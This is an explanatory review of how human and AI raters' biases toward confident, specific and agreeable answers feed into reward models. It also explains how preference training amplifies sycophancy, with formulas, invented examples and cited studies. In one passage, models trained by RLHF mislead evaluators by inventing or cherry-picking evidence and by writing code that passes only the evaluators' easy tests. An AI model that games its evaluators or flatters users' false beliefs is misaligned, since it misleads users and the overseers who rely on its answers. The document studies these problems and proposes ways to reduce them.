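Developers often save money by asking a general-purpose language model to compare answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three such AI judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on the same edited pairs. The judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. With 100 pairs, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The judges' preferences on length and vagueness also differed considerably from people's. All three models have since had several successors, which may behave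 differently.

An AI judge's instructions can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write marking guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request didn't mention agreeing with users, but the supportiveness guide penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony guide rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

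The researchers had searched for 20 values likely to have this effect. When they picked 20 values at random, the AI-written guides sometimes encouraged agreement and sometimes discouraged it. But a developer who wants a supportive chatbot could still end up rewarding a sycophantic one, even if no rater preferred it.

### Biases from raters and biases from the reward model

A bias comes from the raters if people favour a feature when everything else is equal, and from the reward model if only the model favours it. It is harder to tell whether a reward model has strengthened a bias that people already had, because results from people and from reward models are not directly comparable.

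Suppose raters choose answers with lists 55% of the time, all else being equal. Under the reward formula, this preference corresponds to a gap of 0.2 points. A reward model that learned it perfectly would add 0.2 points to every answer with a list, so the answer with the list would score higher in every pair that differed only in having one. A researcher who counted wins would compare this 100% with the raters' 55% and wrongly conclude that the reward model had greatly exaggerated their preference.

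Leng and Bharadwaj both counted wins, which can exaggerate how much biases grew. Taking the majority of three human judges hardly helps, since it raises a 55% preference to only about 57%. The problem doesn't arise when people and reward models have opposite preferences. On Bharadwaj's edited pairs, the five features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices on average (−0.12) but positively with the reward models' (+0.36). It also doesn't arise when a test sets the bias against something important, as Fein's does. If a hedge makes a right answer lose to a wrong one, the penalty for hedging must be large compared with the reward for being correct.

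| Cue | What raters favour | What reward models favour | Likely source of the bias | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence: hedges | Slightly fewer hedges | Far fewer hedges, even at the cost of correctness | Raters, then probably growth in the reward model | Strong that both penalise hedges, weak on growth |
| Confidence: a high stated score | Rarely appears in ratings | High scores, whatever the quality | Reward model | Moderate |
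| Specificity: length | Longer answers | Longer in an older model, shorter in newer ones | Raters at first, then developers' corrections | Moderate to strong |
| Specificity: vagueness and jargon | Much less of both than the models do | More of both | Reward model | Moderate |
| Specificity: precise numbers | More precision, in laboratory studies | Not tested | Unknown | None for reward models |
| Agreement | A little more, depending on the dataset | Sides with wrong users 24% to 63% of the time | Partly raters, with growth in AI judges | Moderate |

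None of these studies tested people and reward models on the same hedged answers, which is the main gap in the evidence on confidence. People might have rejected Fein's hedged but correct answers as often as the reward models did.

Reward models favour vague answers, whereas people generally prefer precise figures and narrow ranges. Bharadwaj's vague answers mentioned many points without explaining any of them, so a reward model may have scored them as thorough because they covered so much. The researchers also tested vagueness with questions about language technology, and people may be more willing to forgive it in career advice.

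Whether a preference for agreement comes from people depends on the type of agreement and who is judging. Chatbot Arena's voters clearly rewarded answers that agreed with them when they were wrong about a personal matter, and a reward model trained on their votes would learn that preference from them. The AI judges favoured flattery on pairs of answers where people were evenly split, so they can't have learned it from those people. Fein's reward models favoured answers that agreed with users who were wrong, on questions the models could otherwise answer. No human raters judged the same answers, so it is unclear whether people share that preference.

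## How training enlarges a small bias in the ratings

If raters choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time, the trained chatbot can end up agreeable far more often than that, because developers train it to earn a high reward, not to reproduce the raters' mix of choices. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They write about sycophancy, but much of their mathematics holds for any feature of an answer, including confidence and precision.

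### From raters' choices to a reward gap

A user asks a chatbot whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. The chatbot can agree or correct them. A rater who compares two agreeing answers, or two corrections, doesn't show how much she values agreement. Only pairs with one of each can lead to different rewards for agreeing and correcting.

The reward formula in the first section, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, turns a difference in reward into a probability. Shapira and colleagues use it in reverse to define a bias statistic:

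$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Here $P$ is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a mixed pair, and the average covers the answers the chatbot tends to give before preference training. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits those choices perfectly, $B$ equals the reward gap, the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average for corrections. If raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

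The 60% is realistic, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found 59% in two of their datasets. In many of those cases, though, the user was right.

$B$ can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then pick the agreeing answer in 54% of mixed pairs, but $B$ is about −0.09 because a 1% win rate implies a very large difference in reward.

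Real reward models also make mistakes about what raters prefer, and they can differ from people on features such as jargon and vagueness. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the theorem for imperfect reward models guarantees a positive gap in the 60% example only when the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average. With larger errors, the gap could be positive or negative.

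### From a reward gap to behaviour

The last step of preference training trades reward against the penalty for drifting away from the base model, which here means the chatbot before this step. The optimisation strength, $\beta$, says how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

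Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. One extra point of reward makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the others at strength 1 and 148 times as likely at strength 5.

Now let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The change in how often the chatbot agrees is

$$\text{agreement after} - \text{agreement before} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}\left(g,\ e^{\beta r}\right)$$

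The covariance is taken over the base model's answers. If agreeing answers have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than corrections, the covariance is positive and training increases agreement. If corrections have the higher average, the covariance is negative.

In the simplest case, every agreeing answer earns 0.41 points more than any correction. Each unit of training strength then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The table shows the results for chatbots that initially agree with false beliefs 30%, 50% or 1% of the time.

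| Optimisation strength | Starts at 30% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 60% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 76% | 88% | 7% |
| 10 | 96% | 98% | 37% |

At strength 1, the chatbot that starts at 50% agrees with users' false beliefs 60% of the time, exactly as often as raters preferred agreement. At higher strengths it agrees more often than that, and by strength 10 it almost never corrects users, even though raters chose corrections 40% of the time. A chatbot that hardly ever agrees with false beliefs before training changes much less. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly disappears when the base model strongly favors the correct answer, whatever the user thinks.

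The average reward gap determines whether sycophancy rises or falls only when optimisation is weak. In the example with the fawning answers, the average gap is slightly negative, but agreement rises at any optimisation strength above about 0.1. Training almost eliminates the fawning answers and makes the other agreeing answers more common. Conversely, if a few corrections earn exceptionally high rewards, strong optimisation can make them more common and reduce sycophancy even when the average gap favours agreement.

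Developers can also use a reward model without training the chatbot further. In a method called best-of-N, the chatbot writes several answers and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. If 30% of a chatbot's answers agree with the user, and each of these scores even slightly higher than every correction, the user will see a correction only when all the answers are corrections. With four answers, the user sees an agreeing one 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), however small the difference in scores. In reality the scores of agreeing answers and corrections overlap, so the effect should be weaker.

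### Tests with real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward gaps favour agreement, using factual questions in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the chatbot's. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user got higher scores on average than answers that didn't. The share was similar for three reward models of quite different sizes. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user only suggested an answer.

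The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different chatbot. Where the gap favoured agreement, sycophancy rose with the number of attempts. On the remaining 60% to 70% of prompts, the chatbot's answers shifted towards correction. Both results occurred because best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, and the reward models scored corrections higher on the remaining prompts. This fits with the choices of Sharma's crowdworkers, who tended to prefer the correction to a convincing endorsement of a misconception.

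These experiments support the claim that a reward gap affects a model's behaviour. They don't test whether raters' preferences produce that gap, because nobody collected human choices on the same answers. The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, and the reward models may have scored the agreeing ones higher for their encouraging tone or their length, which the researchers did not control. Agreeing also isn't a mistake in some of the prompts. One template has the user suggest the correct answer, and one of the printed examples asks for the assistant's favourite colour.

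### When every answer sounds confident

The covariance formula also applies when $g$ marks confident wording. The hypothetical chatbot from the first section was right 60% of the time, and sounded confident on 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Suppose it always gives the same answer to a given question, so that training can change only the wording, and that confident wording earns the same 0.41 points whether or not the answer is right.

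| Optimisation strength | Right answers that sound confident | Wrong answers that sound confident | Confident answers that are right | Rater who goes by tone picks the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 75% | 70% |
| 1 | 86% | 50% | 72% | 68% |
| 5 | 97% | 84% | 63% | 57% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 50% |

Once all of the chatbot's answers sound confident, a confident answer is right only 60% of the time, the same as its answers overall. The raters were right to use tone as a cue when they made their choices, but training on those choices made it useless. They could not notice this without learning which answers turned out to be right, because the answers would seem to be getting better.

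As training gets stronger, hedges become rarer but more informative. Before training, a third of the answers without confident wording are right, and at strength 5 fewer than a quarter are, so a user should take the few remaining hedges seriously. Tone at strength 5 separates right answers from wrong ones about as poorly as it did in the five real models that Sadi and colleagues tested, though their experiment can't show that preference training was the reason.

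The result depends on the assumption that training changes only the wording. A chatbot may also give different answers to the same question on different attempts, and sound confident more often when it is right. Rewarding confidence then makes right answers more common too. If all 100 answers in the original example were attempts at one question, strong optimisation would leave only the confident ones, and 75% of those would be right. So rewarding confidence can improve accuracy when the chatbot's tone is tied to how likely its answer is to be right. It does harm when the chatbot can change its tone without changing its answer, which is presumably easy for a system that can write the same sentence with or without "I think".

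The same reasoning applies to precise answers. If raters favour "366 km" over "about 370 km", a chatbot can get a higher reward by adding a digit, and the extra digit is then no longer a sign that the figure is accurate. However, the direction in which training pushes answers depends on the reward model developers use. Several recent reward models penalise length, for example, so training with them should make answers shorter even if raters like long ones.

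### Evaluators who approve more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, a model answered questions about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. People with relevant experience then had three minutes to judge whether each story answer was right and ten minutes to judge each program. They could read the story and run the programs, and they earned more for correct judgements.

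For the story questions, the researchers trained the model twice, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one that had learned from votes in Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they imitated a hurried rater by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests available, because the human evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests.

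| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False approvals therefore rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, while the answers became barely more accurate. After training, the model invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the story, and wrote programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed other tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often.

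A theorem about raters who see only part of what happens predicts something similar. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons explains it to Filan using the example of a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. He can sweep the dirt under the couch, which makes the house look cleaner than it is, or he can keep carrying the broom past his parents, which gives them an accurate impression of his work but slows it down. If a system does as well as possible by the raters' estimates but could actually do better, it must be doing at least one of these. The invented quotations resemble the first, and padding a correct answer with citations the user doesn't need is closer to the second.

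#### The dispute over the setup

Researchers who tried to build on the story experiment later found serious problems in its code. During training, the model received only the first 482 tokens (word pieces) of each story, although the stories averaged about 5,000, so it lacked the text needed to answer most questions. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but not the story, so they couldn't check the argument against it. The trained model had learned to choose the same option almost every time, regardless of the question.

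The critics reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model that could read whole stories and reason before answering, and they gave the reward model the story as well. Accuracy then rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories again, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the change of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, for which the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

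The first author replied that many training systems shorten their inputs in this way. He also said that withholding the story from the reward model was deliberate, because real raters with little time can't check a long source. He maintains that the experiment illustrates unintended deception.

The critics are right that the experiment shows little about how often ordinary preference training misleads people. The model hasn't read the story, so it can earn a reward only by being persuasive. But a chatbot is in a similar position when it doesn't know the answer and its raters can't check it. The experiment is reasonable evidence that training teaches models to bluff under those conditions, though the size of the effect probably shouldn't be assumed to hold for a modern chatbot.

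### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon found it too flattering. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

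An invented example shows how a modest change in the weights could do this. Suppose the main signal gives corrections a lead of 0.5 points, and users' clicks give agreeing answers a lead of 1 point. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, corrections still lead by 0.2 points. At 40%, agreeing answers lead by 0.1 points, so further optimisation makes the chatbot more sycophantic instead of less.

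Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when people judge answers to their own questions, because people who hold a misconception tend to prefer answers that share it. The votes from Chatbot Arena, where users judged answers to their own questions, fit this conjecture.

OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. In this trial, approval rose while the advice got worse, and the users could not have reported the problem because they didn't experience it as one.

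The episode is weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes may each have contributed. It did not report retraining the model without the clicks to see whether the flattery went away.

### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

Several recent studies find that much of the sycophancy in chatbots is already there before preference training, the stage researchers have usually blamed for it. Preference training typically comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and then supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers.

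*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models for sycophancy after each stage of training. The three tests measured whether models gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and validated users in personal conflicts. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After fine-tuning alone, every model had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. The largest late increase, of 11.7 points in how often OLMo 3 echoed opinions, came from a final stage that rewards answers a program can check.

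Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data, scoring examples along an internal direction in each model that is associated with agreeing. Fine-tuning examples scored about as high on average as preference examples, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them. But preference training works on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so that difference is more relevant than the average. The chosen answers scored higher in all three models, as they must for the amplification argument to hold.

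The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. More importantly, larger chatbots that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizeable part of the fine-tuning examples. A new model could learn sycophancy from those examples. The sycophancy would then appear to come from fine-tuning, even if raters' preferences had caused it in the larger chatbots.

#### A large increase without agreeable data

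*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in the same OLMo 3 model. After the model answered factual questions correctly, the researchers objected with lines such as "That's wrong! Try again." It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. In Yang and colleagues' most similar test, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. That test used maths and medical questions and increasingly forceful arguments, so it may have been too harsh to reveal a new weakness to mild objections.

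The chosen answers in the training data did not agree with users more than the rejected ones did, which rules out the obvious explanation. About 6% of both the chosen and the rejected answers agreed with a user's stance, and when only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

The cause seems to have been the models that wrote the answers. For about half the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer, and a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that training favoured the small model's answers, the trained model's rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy.

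OLMo 3 learned from these pairs by direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In effect, it learned to be more like the large model and less like the small one, including in situations the training data didn't cover. The covariance formula can still describe the outcome, because the implied reward is higher for answers that give in to the user. But one can't predict the reward gap by looking for agreement in the comparisons, so a developer could remove every sycophantic answer from the data and still end up with a more sycophantic chatbot.

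#### Different kinds of giving in

Part of the disagreement comes from counting different behaviours as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. A claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", influenced every model, even straight after pretraining, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable person's. But when a user merely objected to an answer the model had already given, models fresh from pretraining mostly kept it. After later training, every version abandoned its answers more often.

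Yao and colleagues also explain why counting changed answers can mislead. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the suggestion's push is at least as large as the lead of its original answer. If the lead is 1 and the push is 1.5, the model can switch. If later training raises the lead to 2, the same push no longer changes the answer. The model then looks less sycophantic, although it gives the user's claim as much weight as before.

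Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 versions of models from 30 lines of development. They found that models usually gave in to objections even before the later stages of training, which conflicts with Yao's result. The results may differ because Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves, mostly on moral questions, and a model may give up its own answer less readily than one written for it. From the end of pretraining to the finished model, the rate of giving in to a user's opposing opinion typically changed by about 11 percentage points, rising in some lines and falling in others.

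The list of questions on which a particular model gives in did form late in training. In the models that went through fine-tuning, the version after preference training predicted most of that list, while the version straight out of pretraining predicted little of it. This is roughly what we would expect if reward gaps favour agreement on some questions and correction on others, as they did in Shapira's tests. Average sycophancy might then hardly change while the chatbot became more sycophantic on a third of questions and less on the rest. Huang and Cai did not measure rewards, so the connection is a guess.

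None of this contradicts the amplification theorems, which describe how training multiplies a behaviour the model already shows. If a model never agreed with false beliefs, training would have nothing to multiply. But the theorems don't imply that the multiplier is large, or even above 1, in any particular chatbot. There is good evidence that preference training can increase sycophancy, but only weak evidence that it is usually the main source.

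### Whose preferences developers now use

Human ratings are now only one of several signals used to train AI models. In 2025, OpenAI described rewarding its models for being correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its written rules, as well as for being liked by users, but it did not say how much each counted. Outsiders still cannot see the detailed training methods of the leading models, as Yang and colleagues noted in November 2026, so the public does not know how much human preferences count in their training.

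According to Blank and colleagues, the preference data for OLMo 3, an open model, contain about 260,000 pairs of answers. For 125,000 of these, the larger model's answer counted as better by default, and for another 125,000, GPT-4.1 replaced the human rater. The preference data for Tülu 3, an earlier open model, also came from a GPT judge. A theory about human raters explains little about such models directly, though people's preferences may still influence them through the AI judges.

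Shapira and colleagues regard feedback from written rules or AI judges as a promising way to avoid inheriting raters' biases. That would help only if the judges were less biased than people, but the three that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattery far more than people did. If a reward model learned an 80% preference for flattery, close to that of those judges, a chatbot that flattered users in 30% of its answers would do so in 63% after training at an optimisation strength of just 1.

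## Changing what raters see and what they are asked

Developers who want to correct ratings first need to know how much a confident tone affects them compared with being right. This is hard to measure in existing datasets because confident answers may also be longer, more specific and more often correct. An experiment could separate the effects of these features by testing every combination of them.

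### A crossed test

Suppose Anna, the condo owner, asks whether a sale in January 2027 would still meet the residence requirement. Researchers write eight answers of equal length. Four say, correctly, that it would, and four say that it wouldn't. In each group, two answers sound confident and two hedge, and one of each pair gives an exact deadline while the other is vague. To vary whether an answer agrees with Anna, the researchers change her question and keep the answers the same. In one version she adds that she thinks January is fine, and in another that she thinks it is too late, so the same answer agrees with her in one version and contradicts her in the other.

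Raters choose between pairs of these answers, and the researchers fit their choices to a version of the reward formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_c\Delta_c + w_f\Delta_f + w_s\Delta_s + w_a\Delta_a)}}$$

The four terms stand for correctness, confidence, specificity and agreement. Each $\Delta$ is 1 if only answer A has the feature, −1 if only B has it, and 0 otherwise. Each weight $w$ is the reward gap for that feature when everything else is equal. Sharma and colleagues used a similar formula, but they relied on GPT-4 to judge which answers had which features. Here the researchers wrote the answers themselves, so they know which features each one has.

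This invented example weights correctness at 0.8, confidence at 0.6 and specificity at 0.4, and leaves out agreement. The table shows how often raters would choose a wrong answer over a right one that is hedged and vague.

| The wrong answer is | Its lead | Raters choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged and vague | −0.8 | 31% |
| Hedged and specific | −0.4 | 40% |
| Confident and vague | −0.2 | 45% |
| Confident and specific | 0.2 | 55% |

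These raters care more about correctness than about either cue alone, but the two cues together outweigh it. The wrong answer's lead is only 0.2, but training at an optimisation strength of 5 would multiply its probability relative to the right answer's by 2.7.

In the formula, confidence raises the rating of a wrong answer as much as that of a right one. Adding a term for answers that are both confident and right would test this assumption. If raters can recognise mistakes, the term should be positive, because confidence will help right answers more. If it is zero, raters are rewarding a confident tone whether or not the answer is right.

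Having reward models score the same eight answers would fill the main gap in the evidence on hedging. In this example, confidence raises people's ratings three quarters as much as correctness does. If confidence raised the reward model's scores one and a half times as much as correctness, the model would have doubled the raters' bias. Comparing these ratios also avoids the mistake of comparing how often people and models pick the confident answer.

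The test needs about 800 judgments of that kind of pair to tell a 55% preference from an even split, and more if each rater's choices resemble one another. It also needs a check that the confident versions sound confident. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how AI rewriting changes the certainty of scientific claims, offers a model. Participants saw two texts making the same claim, in random order, and marked which one expressed it more confidently. To qualify, they had to give the majority's answer on at least four of five practice items.

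### Separate questions for correctness and preference

If one overall choice mixes accuracy with tone, developers can ask raters about each separately. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) did this to build *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for reward models that handle images. For general questions, three annotators judged whether each of two answers was correct, then chose the better one. If the majority found only one answer correct, that answer won. If both were right or both were wrong, the annotators' preference decided the winner.

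In the invented example, this rule would help a great deal if raters could judge correctness. Suppose they judge each answer correctly 80% of the time, and choose by general preference when they give both answers the same mark. The correct answer, though hedged and vague, would then win 78% of the time instead of 45%.

But tone can affect the correctness question too. Hosking's crowdworkers were asked specifically about factual errors, and they still overlooked more of them in assertive texts. If raters marked the confident wrong answer as correct 50% of the time and the hedged right one 60% of the time, the right answer would win 53% of the time.

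Clearer instructions seem to help somewhat. After pilot tests, Yasunaga and colleagues told annotators to look for major errors and omissions and to ignore debatable details. The share of correctness judgments on which all three annotators agreed rose from 61% to 75%. If annotators make mistakes independently, those figures are consistent with each annotator's accuracy rising from about 85% to 91%. But annotators may also agree because the same confidently stated error misled all three, so accuracy may have improved less than this.

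Developers have given raters very different amounts of guidance. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, while DeepMind's asked raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice. Asking about a specific rule probably makes raters rely less on their general impression of the answer, but it misses any fault that the rules don't cover.

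AI judges can also answer separate questions. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used a fixed procedure to turn AI judges' labels for faithfulness to sources, correctness and completeness into preferences. When the researchers repeated the procedure with labels from other AI judges, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same and 1.2% reversed. This shows the method is stable, but AI judges that miss the same errors would also produce stable results.

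### Hidden items and expert raters

Developers can check raters by mixing in items whose answers the developers already know. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these items should have clear answers and look like the rest. In an experiment with 90 annotators, they compared realistic check items with obvious ones such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got all the check items right were more accurate on the other items than those who missed one. Realistic check items separated the more accurate annotators from the less accurate ones better than obvious checks did.

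Hidden items detect careless raters more easily than biased ones. Liu and colleagues choose pairs for which a reward model predicts the winner with the most certainty. But the prediction may be that certain because the better answer also sounds better, in which case a rater who judges only by tone would pass. The crossed test supplies items better suited to detecting this bias, such as a confident, specific wrong answer paired with a hedged correct one.

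Bonuses for passing also give annotators a reason to work only hard enough to pass. In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model, the check's unreliability then shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of hidden items, so going from 25 items to 100 makes it only about 2.4 times smaller. Without this strategic behaviour, it would shrink exponentially.

Experts can catch mistakes that ordinary raters would miss and that checking against an answer key wouldn't reveal. Yasunaga and colleagues gave experts AI answers to questions on academic subjects and maths. The answers had reached the right result, but the experts found flaws in the reasoning of so many that the researchers discarded 40% of them. At the $250 an hour the researchers offered, a comparison that took three experts ten minutes each would cost $125, so developers probably have to save experts for questions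 where mistakes matter most or where other raters disagree.

### Search results and AI explanations

A cheaper option is to help ordinary raters check the advice. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw only the claim, some saw it with ten Wikipedia passages, and others saw it with ChatGPT's explanation of whether it was true.

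People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. They also worked faster with explanations, averaging 1.01 minutes per claim against 2.53 with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people were right only 35% of the time, worse than with no help. They would have done slightly better overall by accepting ChatGPT's verdict every time, since it was right on 78% of the claims.

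*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial at Google DeepMind that found a way to help raters without misleading them. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker did better than people overall (87.7% against 75.1%), but worse on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The researchers tested nine kinds of assistance on these difficult sentences. The table compares some of the results with those of Si and colleagues.

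| Study | What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | No help | 61% | 49% |
| Si and colleagues | Search passages | 79% | 54% |
| Si and colleagues | AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Jain and colleagues | No help | 71% | 62% |
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% |
| Jain and colleagues | The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

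Of the nine kinds of help tested, only search results with quotations significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). With that many tests, one such result could easily be luck, but it fits the earlier experiment. Raters seem to do better when the assistant finds the evidence and leaves the conclusion to them.

The best combination in the trial used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise used the majority vote of people who were shown search results and quotations. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the people had no assistance. Part of that gain may have come from practice, because the raters had less experience when they gave the unassisted ratings. In a later round, the assistance no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. A similar combination with unassisted people was right 90.3%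 of the time in that round.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran a trial on a wider range of tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They showed people the two likeliest answers from the model GPT-5-mini, with explanations, on questions where the model had little confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so people had mostly adopted good suggestions without getting much better at catching bad ones.

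For training, this difference matters more than the average. If raters accept the assistant's mistakes, the reward model learns to reward answers that contain those mistakes, and optimisation can make the mistakes more common. An assistant that is right 95% of the time could still leave raters unable to see the errors a chatbot is most likely to learn to make.

Developers also have to decide what raters should do when checking doesn't settle which answer is better. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, could use search engines and leading chatbots, but the researchers still found many pairs of answers extremely ambiguous. They gave priority to objective pairs and dropped those that an annotator couldn't decide. This keeps guesses out of the data but leaves fewer examples of the uncertain personal questions that people often bring to chatbots.

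If fact-checking tools are good enough, a developer might leave the judging of long factual answers to AI. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI judges with such tools agreed with the reference labels on these answers more often than human annotators did. Without the tools, GPT-4o's agreement ranged from 63% to 78% depending on how the prompt was worded.

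### Raters who did not write the question

Search tools help with facts, but a rater may also choose an answer because it supports her own opinion. A conjecture by Shapira and colleagues about people who rate answers to their own questions suggests having someone else do the rating, though they didn't test it.

An invented example shows when this could work. Suppose people who hold a misconception choose the answer that endorses it 65% of the time, and people who don't hold it choose that answer 35% of the time. If the person who asked holds the misconception and rates the answers, the reward gap is 0.62 points in favour of the misconception. If other people rate them and 30% share the misconception, they choose the endorsing answer 44% of the time, and the gap is 0.24 points in favour of the correction. But if 80% share it, the gap is 0.36 points in favour of the misconception.

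Independent raters may still prefer the agreeing answer because it seems kinder to the person asking. They also know less about what that person needed. For example, someone who asks how to talk to a difficult sister can judge better than a stranger whether the advice suits the sister. Developers could ask users whether an answer was useful to them and ask other people whether it was right.

Researchers could test this conjecture by running the crossed test with two groups. One group would rate answers to their own questions, and the other would rate the same answers as responses to a stranger's questions. If Shapira and colleagues are right, the first group should give more weight to agreement.

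### Critiques and debate

An AI critic points out possible flaws in an answer before the rater judges it. Jain and colleagues cite work by McAleese and colleagues (2024) on CriticGPT, a model trained to do this. CriticGPT outperformed individual humans, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. A critic that finds more real flaws also tends to invent more, and a rater who can't check an answer may also be unable to check a criticism of it.

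In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and challenge each other's arguments, and a person decides which answer is right. The hope is that false claims are easier to attack than to defend. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the person can question it.

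The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and each had two possible answers. People answered first, then read three short rounds of debate and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

The evidence for debate is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. The debate group started below chance, perhaps partly through bad luck, so some improvement was likely once people reconsidered. The percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the difference in final accuracy (57.6% against 48.8%) could be due to chance. The researchers also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

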